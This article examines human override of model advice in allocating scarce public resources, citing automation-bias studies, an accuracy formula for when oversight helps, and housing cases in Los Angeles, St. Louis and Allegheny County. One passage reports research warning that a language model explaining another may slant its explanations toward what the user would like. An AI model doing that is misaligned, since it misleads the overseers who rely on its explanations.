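# Human override of AI advice in allocating scarce public resources

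## Advice, decisions and overrides

Human override of AI advice is an arrangement in which a computer model scores or ranks cases, such as households applying for public housing, and an official makes the decision and may depart from the model's output. Public agencies use or plan such arrangements for housing, benefits, job-seeker support and child-protection investigations. These resources are scarce. Housing agencies have more eligible households than flats, and child-protection agencies receive more reports of possible harm than their investigators have time to examine.

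Officials tend to like the idea of letting people override AI advice. Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues found in *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) that housing policymakers in Los Angeles want AI to work alongside people, and European law requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The reasoning is that a model has only recorded information, whereas a caseworker may have met the client and can reject a foolish recommendation.

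The power to override a model helps only if the caseworker can pick out the bad recommendations. Most modern models present their mistakes in the same form as their correct answers, so a risk score of 14 looks the same whether it is right or wrong. Whether such a model is worth having as an adviser depends on how often people correct its mistakes and how often they replace its correct answers with wrong ones, both of which researchers can measure.

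### Rationing by rank

Johnston and colleagues cite official figures showing that Los Angeles had about 75,300 homeless people in January 2024 and 22,266 units of permanent housing, most of them already occupied. With so few vacancies, whether a household gets housing depends less on whether it meets some standard of need than on how it ranks among the households that do.

Overriding a ranking means comparing households, but the person doing it often has new information about only one of them. Suppose that ten flats fall vacant and a model ranks sixty households. A caseworker visits the household in fourteenth place, finds the mother far more ill than her file shows, and moves the family up to eighth. The household that was tenth is now eleventh and gets nothing. The caseworker may be right about the mother and still have made the allocation worse, because the displaced household's file may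 also understate its troubles, and no one visited that household to check.

Child protection has the same structure, with investigators' time in place of flats. A hotline worker who sends an investigator to one address leaves fewer hours for the others. (Here many families would rather not receive the "resource", which makes a mistaken visit costly in its own right.)

An agency can rarely settle the ranking by rule and leave its frontline staff nothing to decide. The political scientist Michael Lipsky explained why in his 1980 book *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, about teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public face to face. Their cases vary too much for rules to anticipate, and the work requires judgements about people. They also have more cases than time, so they develop shortcuts and private priorities, which become in practice the policy that the public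 experiences. Discretion lets workers consider facts that the form omits, but it also lets them favour polite clients.

Agencies therefore adopt models partly to restrain discretion, yet keep discretion as a safeguard against the model, and these aims conflict. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, describes the problem in terms that also apply to allocating public resources. A model predicts from recorded facts, such as age and past charges. A judge has those facts plus others that never reach the record, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. But the judge is also swayed by fatigue and the defendant's demeanour, which carry little or no information. Overriding the model improves decisions when the value of the unrecorded facts exceeds the error added by such influences.

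### Three kinds of tool

How much of the advice an official can check depends on the type of tool that produces it. The oldest type is the points score, a total that anyone can add up from published rules. The VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire on vulnerability that many North American homelessness services have used, has 35 questions and yields a score from 0 to 17. In Los Angeles, people who scored 8 or more used to join a queue, ordered by score, for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with the help of a case manager. A caseworker who doubts a score of 6 can check the answers for one that looks wrong. This check will not reveal a flaw in the rules themselves, which can rank people badly even though they are transparent.

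The points may come from statistical analysis. The Public Safety Assessment, which American courts use before trial, draws on nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its designers seem to have fitted the weights to data and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. A clerk can still recompute the result by hand, which is what matters for oversight.

With a learned model, the clerk loses this ability. A computer fits the rule to past cases, and the rule may combine hundreds of small decision trees, each of which splits cases on a few facts and contributes a little to the final score. Pennsylvania's parole board has used such a model, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no other example in criminal risk assessment, where simpler formulas still dominate. The user sees the inputs and the score, so they can notice that a child's age was mistyped, but the screen doesn't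 show whether the model gives a correct age the wrong weight.

A caseworker can ask a language model to explain its recommendation and will get reasons in good prose. But those reasons are another output of the same model, and nothing guarantees that they describe the computation behind the recommendation. Specialists who study the internal workings of language models have tools that a housing officer lacks, and they also struggle to get reliable explanations. They increasingly use one model to explain another, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, warns that the explaining model can spread its own systematic errors across everything it describes and may slant its explanations towards what it infers the user would like.

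### Who makes the decision

In an adviser design, the model gives a score or a suggestion and a person decides. In a decider design, the model's output takes effect without anyone judging the individual case, although someone may audit the results later. An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation, and a corrective override is one where the recommendation was wrong. The overseer is the person responsible for checking, who may be the caseworker, a supervisor or an auditor.

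The adviser and decider designs are harder to tell apart in practice. If an overseer approves every recommendation, an AI meant only to advise is in effect making the decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three standards that people might mean by effective oversight. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over once the system has failed or reached its limits. Error detection requires the person to spot bad outputs and decide whether to override them. The most demanding is synergy, where the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone so reliably that the two together do better than either would alone. Promises of human oversight usually sound like error detection. But an overseer who detects some errors and introduces more leaves the public worse off, so the fairer test seems to be synergy, or at least whether the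 person and the model together do better than the model alone.

According to philosophical work on oversight, an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own conduct, and the intention to do the job properly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) drew on this list in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, then asked groups of psychologists and computer scientists to oversee a language model that had graded student tests. The experts had sample solutions and formal authority to object, but only 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Caseworkers have more material to review in each case, and no sample solutions to check it against.

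### Following too much, and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite available signs that the machine is wrong. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of resulting error. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In child protection, an example would be failing to follow up a worrying call because its risk score is low. People make an error of commission when they act on a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. An example would be sending an investigator solely because the score is high, when the caller's account points the other way.

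The founding experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), used a simulated flight task rather than a welfare decision. It compared people working with and without a computer aid, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, steering with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that required pressing a button. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It gave correct directions for 88 events, stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map never did, so the students could catch every one of the aid's errors by checking the screen.

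Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. They made these errors even though, on average, they underestimated how many events the aid announced, guessing 81 percent when the true figure was 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

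The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students, a result that summaries of automation bias often leave out. The aid reduced accuracy on the events where it failed but improved it on the far more numerous events where it worked.

In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried adding a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction, and training people that they must verify. None of these obvious remedies reduced either kind of error. Teaching people about automation bias cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. That pattern makes sense, since an instruction gives people something to be suspicious of.

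These findings may apply less to professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared studies that found automation bias with studies that did not. Many of the positive results came from paid online participants with no stake in the task or knowledge of it, and the evidence was much weaker or absent where domain experts did work that matched their real jobs. Cadets also did better than the general public in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). Members of the American public switched from their own identification to an AI's wrong recommendation in 9.0 percent of trials, compared with 3.9 percent for cadets at the West Point military academy. These rates are far below Skitka's, but participants had to form an opinion before seeing the advice, and the study did not test omissions. Caseworkers' expertise should help them, but they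 are short of time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting took extra effort.

The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's recommendation even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in 2015, after finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster when they see both make the same mistake. It is harder to identify than automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* counts any failure to follow correct advice as aversion, but the person may have had a reason that turned out to be wrong. The motive makes no difference to the client, because a good recommendation goes unused either way.

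Officials can also be inconsistent in ways that averages hide. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in experiments in the Netherlands, in which participants judged a teacher's performance after being given a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert in either an initial study of 605 people or a second study of 904. The second study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, regardless of the prediction's supposed source. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

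When the researchers repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, the pattern did not appear. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, had become public shortly before, and the researchers suspect that it had made officials more wary. There is therefore some evidence for selective adherence, but it is inconsistent. Selective adherence still matters for allocation because even if a model is equally accurate for two groups, its advice could lead to unequal treatment if officials question harsh recommendations about one group and accept them for the other.

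### When oversight beats the model

A little arithmetic connects all this. Let *a* be the probability that the model is right. Let *r* be the probability that the person ends up right when the model is right, and *c* the probability that the person ends up right when the model is wrong. The accuracy of the pair is then

*a·r* + (1 − *a*)·*c*

The model alone scores *a*. Subtracting one from the other shows that oversight improves on the model only if

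(1 − *a*)·*c* > *a*·(1 − *r*)

The left side is the share of all cases in which the person corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which the person changes a correct answer to a wrong one.

Suppose an overseer accepts correct advice 95 percent of the time and corrects half of the model's errors (*r* = 0.95, *c* = 0.50). If the model is right in 90 percent of cases, then out of 1,000 cases it makes 100 errors, and the overseer corrects 50 of them but wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct answers. Together they are right in 90.5 percent of cases, slightly better than the model alone. If the model improves to 95 percent, it makes only 50 errors. The overseer corrects 25 of them but wrongly overrides 47.5 of the 950 correct answers. Their combined accuracy is then 92.75 percent, which is worse than the model's 95 percent alone.

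This overseer breaks even at a model accuracy of about 0.91. Above that, the official has to get better just to avoid doing harm. At 0.95, the official would need to catch more than 95 percent of errors or accept correct advice more than 97 percent of the time. In practice, *r* and *c* will change as the model does. The errors that remain in a better model may be subtler, and a person who has seen it succeed for months may stop looking for them, so *c* could well fall as the model improves.

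Skitka's experiment fits the formula. The aid was right on 88 events in every 100. Students who used it responded correctly to 83.03 of those 88 (*r* = 0.94) and to 5.64 of the other 12 (*c* = 0.47). In total, they responded correctly to 88.67 events in every 100, 0.67 more than the aid.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the same two quantities for language models on 3,957 questions about such things as factual errors, bias and unsafe plans, with groups of three people voting on each answer. In one condition people saw three candidate answers from the model, with short rationales and in random order. In another the model split the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. On questions that the model got wrong on its own, the people's accuracy fell from 36.7 percent without help to 20.6 percent with the candidate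 answers. On questions it got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 points. Help from the model had made them better where it was right and worse where it was wrong. (Shi and colleagues caution that these are comparisons between conditions and do not establish cause.)

| Case | *a* | *r* | *c* | Errors repaired | Errors added | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example, weaker model | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.905 |
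| Example, stronger model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.0475 | 0.9275 |
| Skitka, flight task | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Shi and colleagues, candidate answers | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Shi and colleagues, divided task | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

For a yes-or-no decision, the inequality means that oversight helps if more than half of all overrides are corrective, because every override either corrects an error or introduces one. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) includes a similar requirement in its formal conditions for a pair to outperform both of its members. It uses a term from psychology, "broken leg" cases, for those that justify an override. A formula that is usually accurate may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore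 the prediction. However, people also think they have found such cases when they haven't. In the example with the stronger model, only about a third of the overrides are corrective.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) splits *r* and *c* into the person's own accuracy and the person's skill at telling good advice from bad. Suppose an official is right 70 percent of the time without advice, switches to the advice 80 percent of the time when only the advice is right, and switches 30 percent of the time when only the official's first opinion is right. Then *r* is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.94, and *c* is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49, close to the values for the overseer above. In this model, *c* can never exceed the person's own accuracy, because someone who would have got the case wrong alone cannot correct wrong advice. The calculation also assumes that the person and the machine find different cases hard. Often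 they find the same cases hard, which makes *c* even lower.

Independent information, meaning facts about the case that the overseer gets from a source other than the AI, is very important. A caseworker who reads only the database the AI uses has little to add to its advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) proves a version of this point. In its model, a human and an AI together can outperform each of them alone only if the overlap between what they know stays below a threshold. Even below that threshold, bypassing the human is better if the AI is strong enough.

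The experiments as a whole are not encouraging for the adviser design, though they are less bleak than a few vivid failures suggest. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on people working with generative AI, which includes language models. People with AI did about half a standard deviation (0.53) better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, had found a shortfall of 0.23 in an almost entirely separate set of studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis come from experiments that also tested the AI by itself. The rest can show that AI advice helps people decide, but not whether those people improve on the AI's advice.

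Results vary widely around these averages, and some human-AI pairs succeed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked uncontested court cases against a series of legal requirements, with an AI recommendation on each. The pair generally outperformed both the unaided reviewers and the AI alone, and the reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. Legal requirements give a reviewer something definite to check, which is missing when the question is whether a family will be homeless again in a year.

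### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives all errors equal weight. Missing a child in danger is worse than making a needless visit, so an overseer who makes more mistakes may still do less harm if those mistakes are less serious. In the example with the stronger model, oversight does as much good as harm when the average error it corrects is 1.9 times as harmful as the average error it adds. Accuracy is also a poor guide when the outcome is rare. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, if fewer than 5 percent of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts an offence is useless even though it is right more than 95 percent of the time.

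The formula also assumes that there is a right answer. One official may want to house the people most likely to die on the street, another those whom a flat would help most, and these are different people. If an official overrides a model because they disagree with the goal it was built for, the formula will record a prediction error even though the official has not made one. Even when everyone agrees on the goal, nobody observes how a family refused a flat would have fared with one, so in live allocation *a*, *r* and *c* are estimates at best.

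Comparisons of accuracy leave out accountability. A family that loses its place in the queue may reasonably want a person who can explain the decision and reconsider it, even if that person is slightly less accurate than the model. This is a serious argument for keeping an official in charge, but only if the official has the time, information and authority to disagree. Gaube and colleagues warn that an institution may give a person responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it.

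## Los Angeles: housing officials who want an adviser

Officials who shape how Los Angeles allocates housing to homeless people would like help from AI, as long as a person makes the final decision. Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 of them by video for 60 to 75 minutes each. Ten advised the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority, the agency that sets the rules for matching people to housing, and three represented leading service providers. Four had worked as caseworkers or as matchers, the staff who pair clients with vacant units, and two had been homeless themselves. The group is small, but its members have enough influence to get an AI tool adopted or to stop it.

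### The questionnaire and its faults

Some of AI's appeal comes from dissatisfaction with the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that scores people on 35 questions. A score of 8 or more gave people priority for permanent supportive housing, a score of 4 to 7 led to rapid rehousing, a short-term rent subsidy, and anyone under 4 could get services but no housing. White clients tended to score higher than others, and the score was a poor measure of vulnerability. The questionnaire's creators have said repeatedly that they did not design it to match people to housing.

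It also relies on what clients report about themselves. Clients may know that a high score leads to housing, and their caseworkers want them housed. Three of the officials thought these incentives inflated the scores.

The points and cut-offs are also not based on data about how people fared after getting help or how often units fall vacant, as *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues, 2023) points out. A score of 12 marks someone as vulnerable but does not show that supportive housing would help them more than a cheaper rent subsidy.

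Los Angeles has since revised the questionnaire and uses the score to decide who is eligible, no longer who comes first.

### The model the officials saw

Johnston and colleagues built their interviews around the learned model that Tang and colleagues had designed to replace this system. Two of the model's four designers, Eric Rice and Phebe Vayanos, also worked on the interview study, so the officials were assessing the research team's own proposal.

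The model assigns each new client to a queue. From the client's questionnaire answers and the database of contacts with homeless services, it estimates the chance that the client will stay out of homelessness for two years with each type of help, including no housing at all. It then subtracts a price from each estimate and picks the option with the most left over. For a client with recorded facts *x*, it chooses the option *t* that maximises

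*m*ₜ(*x*) − *μ*ₜ

where *m*ₜ(*x*) is the estimated chance of success with option *t*, and *μ*ₜ is the price of that option. Nobody pays this price. It represents roughly what the unit could have achieved for someone else, so it rises as units become scarcer.

In an invented example, the price is 0.05 for rapid rehousing, 0.22 for supportive housing and zero for no housing. One client's chances are 0.50 with no housing, 0.60 with rapid rehousing and 0.75 with supportive housing. After subtracting the prices, these become 0.50, 0.55 and 0.53, so she joins the queue for rapid rehousing, even though supportive housing would serve her best. Another client's chances are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70. His become 0.30, 0.35 and 0.48, so he joins the queue for supportive housing. Each queue is first come, first served, and people with identical records go to the same one.

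The designers can add fairness constraints, which change the calculation for each racial group. Allocation parity means that groups receive housing at equal rates, and outcome parity means that they exit homelessness at equal rates. The two differ in Los Angeles, where Black clients receive supportive housing at least as often as other groups but return to homelessness much more often.

The officials saw a projected gain of 2 percent, or 300 more clients leaving homelessness, whichever kind of parity the model enforced. In a revised version of their paper, Tang and colleagues put the gain at 5.16 percent, or about 500 people a year. The share of people with a good outcome would rise from 59.46 percent under the historical allocation to 62.53 percent under the model. If no one received housing, it would be 54.25 percent. The historical allocation therefore adds 5.21 percentage points and the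 model would add 8.28, a large improvement if the estimates are right.

These figures come from a simulation. Tang and colleagues used further models to estimate how clients would have fared with different help. They counted an outcome as good if the database showed no contact with a shelter, a safe haven or a street outreach team in the following two years. By that measure, someone who left the county and slept rough elsewhere would seem to count as a success.

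The estimates also assume that the questionnaire and the database contain all the relevant facts caseworkers used to assign housing in the past. Suppose two groups of clients look the same on file, but caseworkers know that one group is much sicker and give that group supportive housing. Those clients may well do worse than the others despite the help, and the model will then underestimate how much supportive housing helps. Tang and colleagues think the assumption is probably reasonable because the questionnaire covers vulnerability so broadly, but the officials' comments in interviews suggest otherwise.

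### What the officials said

Before the interview, ten of the 13 had mixed feelings about using AI for matching, two were positive and one was negative. Afterwards, five were positive, seven had mixed feelings and the same one was negative. Nobody became less favourable. (Johnston and colleagues count four people whose view improved, but their table of individual answers has five, two of whom only moved from mixed to leaning positive.)

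Officials who had already considered AI for matching were more cautious. None of the six ended up plainly positive, compared with five of the seven who had not considered it. Thirteen people are too few to establish a pattern, but the difference is a reason to doubt that the enthusiasm would last.

Ten officials wanted people to stay involved and saw AI as one more resource for a human matcher to consult. They hoped it would cut tedious work for overstretched staff and reduce human bias. The one opponent could not imagine a computer doing what was "supposed to be a human connection".

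Officials also distrusted the records that a model would learn from, calling them "horrible", "messy" and "really crappy". Case managers forget to update files, and some agencies take the database less seriously than others, so their clients could lose out. Staff often record that a client has been housed without recording whether the housing worked. Tang and colleagues traced the differences between their model's assignments and the historical ones to facts from the database, such as employment status, rather than to the questionnaire. The projected gain may therefore depend on the records that officials trust least.

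They also disagreed about fairness. One preferred allocation parity, because a model designed for equal outcomes might build on a history of neglecting Latino and Asian clients. Another objected that not everybody needs supportive housing. Whichever definition of fairness the model used, some matchers would have a reason to override it even when its predictions were right.

One official came close to predicting automation bias. The official said that case managers make judgements quickly and under stress, and tend to follow guidelines because they assume they don't know the full history. The official saw a danger in "a suggestion or a preference that becomes a rule".

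### Which reasons depend on inspecting the model

Caseworkers know things the database leaves out, which is the most concrete reason for keeping a person in charge. One official explained that the database does not necessarily distinguish a man with a prosthetic leg and asthma from a man with schizophrenia and chronic lung disease. It may not show that a client who spent years in jail would find a shared shelter traumatic. A caseworker can act on such facts without understanding the model, but understanding it would help her use them better. The model may already account for part of the effect of schizophrenia through other facts that tend to accompany it, and a caseworker who cannot see this may count the illness twice.

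The officials and the model's designers cannot both be entirely right about this. If caseworkers have been acting on important facts missing from the database, they have something to contribute as overseers, but the model's estimates are suspect. If the database contains everything relevant, the estimates are sounder and caseworkers have less reason to override them.

Human contact and bargaining do not depend on inspecting the model at all. Los Angeles has eight service regions, and an official whose region sometimes runs short of units described begging the others for some. Staff could go on doing this, and go on meeting clients, even if the model made every assignment. These are good reasons to employ people, but they don't show that those people should be able to override the model. (The same official said that when a politician calls about a particular client, staff have to comply whatever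 the client's score. Discretion lets in that kind of influence too.)

Accountability was more prominent in Britain. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, interviewed 17 policymakers, practitioners and charity staff about AI in local public services, with a focus on children with special educational needs. One said that AI should not currently make decisions affecting matters such as benefit payments. Others described a mismatch between the people formally responsible for overseeing AI and those with the authority or ability to act. Officials who have to explain a refusal to a family need to be able to inspect the model's reasons for recommending it, because otherwise they can only say that the model recommended it.

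A caseworker can correct a wrong entry by asking the client. But if the model has learned a wrong rule from years of poor records, the error can affect every client. An auditor might find it by comparing results across thousands of cases, but a matcher handling one case at a time almost certainly won't. Overriding individual recommendations therefore does little about bad data, one of the officials' main worries.

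### A preference that nobody tested

Johnston and colleagues did not test whether the officials would still want the adviser if they understood how little of the model a matcher could inspect. They chose not to explain the technical details of how the model makes assignments or the assumptions behind them, and they did not always correct misconceptions about AI. The model was also only a proposal, whereas staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, work with one that is in use.

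The interview slides covered transparency only in the sense that clients would know their place in line and their estimated wait, which wouldn't tell them why the model chose that queue. Some officials doubted that sharing even this information was wise. They feared losing clients' trust if a promised date slipped, and one thought people told to expect a ten-year wait would stop engaging with the government.

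In simulations by Tang and colleagues, average waits after assessment fall from a historical 213–373 days to 18–30 days. The queues are short largely because the model limits them to about 23 of every 100 people assessed, roughly the share that the historical supply of housing can cover, and leaves the rest with no place in line for housing.

The projected gains also assume, as Johnston and colleagues acknowledge, that matchers follow every recommendation. The officials therefore endorsed an adviser design after seeing projections for a decider design. Nobody has estimated the results of the adviser design. If matchers overrode the model for half of all clients, without regard to who benefits, and gave them the help they would have received historically, roughly half of the gain would disappear. If they overrode it only when they knew something important, the results could be better than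 projected. Overrides could also upset racial parity, because parity depends on the whole allocation and a matcher sees one client at a time.

### Similar preferences elsewhere

Danish caseworkers expressed much the same preference in a vote. In October 2019, Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller gave about 35 of them a scenario about an unemployed 40-year-old with arthritis and early signs of depression (*Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making*, 2021). The caseworkers discussed four decisions in groups, then voted individually on whether an algorithm could make each decision, advise on it or do neither.

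| Decision | May decide | May advise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request medical documents | 9 | 14 | 0 |
| Begin with a "soft start" internship | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| Judge whether the internship is going well | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| Move to a less demanding internship on health grounds | 1 | 13 | 7 |

Of the 86 votes, 66 were for advice. The caseworkers valued it partly because an algorithm's recommendation could help them persuade a manager to pay for a medical report, or a client to accept an internship. But a caseworker who has cited the algorithm to a manager one week will find it harder to dismiss the next. Another caseworker wanted warnings that nobody would archive, so that the judgement remained the caseworker's own. That would make overriding easier, but would leave no record for checking whether the overrides were right.

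Some of the votes looked less secure after further interviews. Nine people had been willing to let an algorithm request medical documents, which seemed a simple decision, but caseworkers interviewed later explained that a client may take the request as a sign of distrust, so the timing matters. The workshop did not distinguish learned models from systems with explicit rules, so, like the Los Angeles interviews, it did not test the preference against opacity. Danish job centres already had an algorithm that predicted long-term unemployment, and caseworkers were much less positive about it than the votes suggest. Flügge and colleagues observed that they struggled to understand it and were unsure of its value.

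People can judge advice more reliably when they can compare it with something. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. She could check the summary against the assessment, found that it was badly wrong, and so avoided what might have been the wrong care plan. A matcher who is given a prediction about the next two years of someone's life has nothing comparable to check it against.

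Much of the other help practitioners ask for is also easy to check. Four of the Los Angeles officials wanted a tool to show which housing a client was eligible for, and a caseworker could verify its answers against the published criteria. Social workers interviewed for *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024) most often suggested using AI to find support services for clients, and next most often to sort incoming enquiries.

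*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could help trace themes through a case. But they could not correctly identify which case notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. The researchers concluded that the models should aid caseworkers, not replace them. That is sensible, but if the models do worse on complex cases, their advice is less reliable where caseworkers need it most.

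One of the British interviewees argued that agencies should rely more on AI because they can monitor a tool for bias but cannot observe a person's thinking. The argument is fair for an agency that can compare thousands of cases, but it does not help a caseworker who has only one. Support for human decisions may also have little basis in evidence. Participants in *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) wanted human caseworkers to decide eligibility, but their preferences rested more on beliefs about people and AI than on data about how well either performed.

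### Whether discretion helped in St. Louis

Officials who want a person to have the final say assume that people depart from the standard choice for good reasons. In *Discretionary Trees*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2023) looked for evidence of this in the records of 12,546 households that entered the St. Louis homelessness system between 2007 and 2014. No AI advised the caseworkers, and the city had no explicit formula for setting priorities.

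The researchers first had a computer search for short rules, at most four questions deep, that would reproduce the caseworkers' decisions. One rule gave transitional housing to households headed by a man on a low income who had called the homelessness hotline before or was under 23. The rules matched 9,481 decisions. The researchers counted the other 3,065, nearly a quarter, as discretion.

Pokharel and colleagues then examined two groups of households. Caseworkers had given transitional housing to 688 households that the rules would have sent to an emergency shelter, a less intensive form of help. They had sent 749 households to a shelter when the rules predicted transitional housing. A statistical model estimated how much transitional housing would reduce each household's chance of returning to homelessness. The researchers compared each group's average estimated reduction with those of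 1,000 random groups of the same size, drawn from households for which the rules predicted the same service.

The households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing stood to gain more than random groups, while those moved down to a shelter stood to lose about as much as a random group. The households moved in either direction were less vulnerable than average, so caseworkers seem to have kept to the standard choice for the neediest households and used their discretion on the rest.

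This is evidence that discretion can improve on a crude rule, but it is much weaker evidence about overriding a learned model. Pokharel and colleagues also fitted a more complex model to the same records, and it predicted the caseworkers' choices far better than the short rules did. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.95 for emergency shelter and 0.94 for transitional housing, compared with 0.76 and 0.87 for the rules. Much of what looked like discretion therefore followed patterns in the database, which a model could copy. The researchers take this consistency as a sign that the caseworkers were not arbitrary. That seems right, although consistent prejudice would be just as predictable.

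The estimated gains also come from the database. If a caseworker moved a family up because of something she noticed in conversation, the estimate does not count any benefit from what she noticed. A model that allocated transitional housing by estimated gain would also look better than it is, because it would be choosing by the same measure used to grade it.

Transitional housing was limited, so moving some households up meant moving others down. Caseworkers were good at finding households that would gain more than most from the better service but, as far as these estimates can show, no better than chance at finding the ones that would lose least without it.

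## Allegheny County: a learned model that ranks people for housing

Since August 2020, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has ranked homeless people for housing with a learned model called the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA). The AHA replaced the VI-SPDAT questionnaire. In 2019, about 800 places in longer-term housing fell vacant and the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households, so fewer than half could get a place.

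### How the score works

The AHA uses records that the county already holds, so a worker can produce a score by pressing a button. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020), the records cover contact with child welfare, jail, courts, juvenile probation, health care, homeless services and public housing, along with age, gender and local poverty rates. They exclude health care paid for by private insurers. The developers built over 370 variables for a single adult. For an adult in a family, they built 1,106, because they also used relatives' records.

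The developers wanted to predict the harm people would suffer if they stayed homeless, but no database records that directly. They chose three events in the following year as stand-ins: an inpatient mental health stay, a booking into the county jail, and at least four emergency room visits. They also tried to predict future homelessness, but those models were less accurate and they dropped the idea. About 85 percent of people who got no long-term housing did not reappear in the homelessness records within a year, and nobody knows how many of them had found a home.

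A separate model scores the client from 1 to 20 for each event. A score of 20 earns five points, 18–19 earns four, 15–17 three, 10–14 two and 5–9 one. A client who scores 20 for jail, 12 for emergency visits and 4 for a mental health stay gets 5 + 2 + 0 = 7 points out of 15. The developers divided the totals into ten equal groups to produce the final score from 1 to 10.

Anyone can check the last step, but the three scores that go into it come from learned models. Staff see the final number and a quality indicator, which shows whether the county has held a record on the client for at least 90 days.

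According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), a vacancy goes to the household with the highest score on the relevant waiting list. The original rules sorted people into priority groups, partly by score, and offered the vacancy to whoever in the top group had waited longest. A coordinator remains "ultimately responsible" for each referral, and staff can discuss a case if the score seems inconsistent with what the client has told them.

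On paper, the AHA advises staff, but they have little room to depart from its advice. Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, note that strict eligibility rules limit workers' ability to change a client's position, far more than in bail decisions or child-protection screening. They also calculated what clients would have scored before the AHA existed, and found no clear relation between those scores and who got a place once eligibility was taken into account. After the launch, each extra point raised a client's odds of a place by about 35 percent. The rules require staff to use the score, so this change is not evidence of automation bias.

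### The questionnaire as an override

The main way to challenge a score is a second assessment called Alt-AHA, which consists of the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted the same three events. The developers intended it for people with too little history in the county's records.

Intake workers must use the alternative assessment if the quality indicator is low, if the client arrived in the county within the last 90 days or has not lived there consistently, or if the client is fleeing domestic violence and may have been unable to use services. They sometimes use it in other cases, when they think the AHA score understates how vulnerable someone is. They have to record a reason. The AHA still produces its own score, and the higher of the two determines the client's priority.

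Alt-AHA works as an override because it adds independent information. The client can report an ambulance trip in another state or an illness that no county agency has treated.

But this override can only raise a score, so the questionnaire cannot lower someone the AHA has ranked too high, and the people they displace will not know. A second formula calculates the new score from the questionnaire answers, so the worker's own judgement doesn't enter it.

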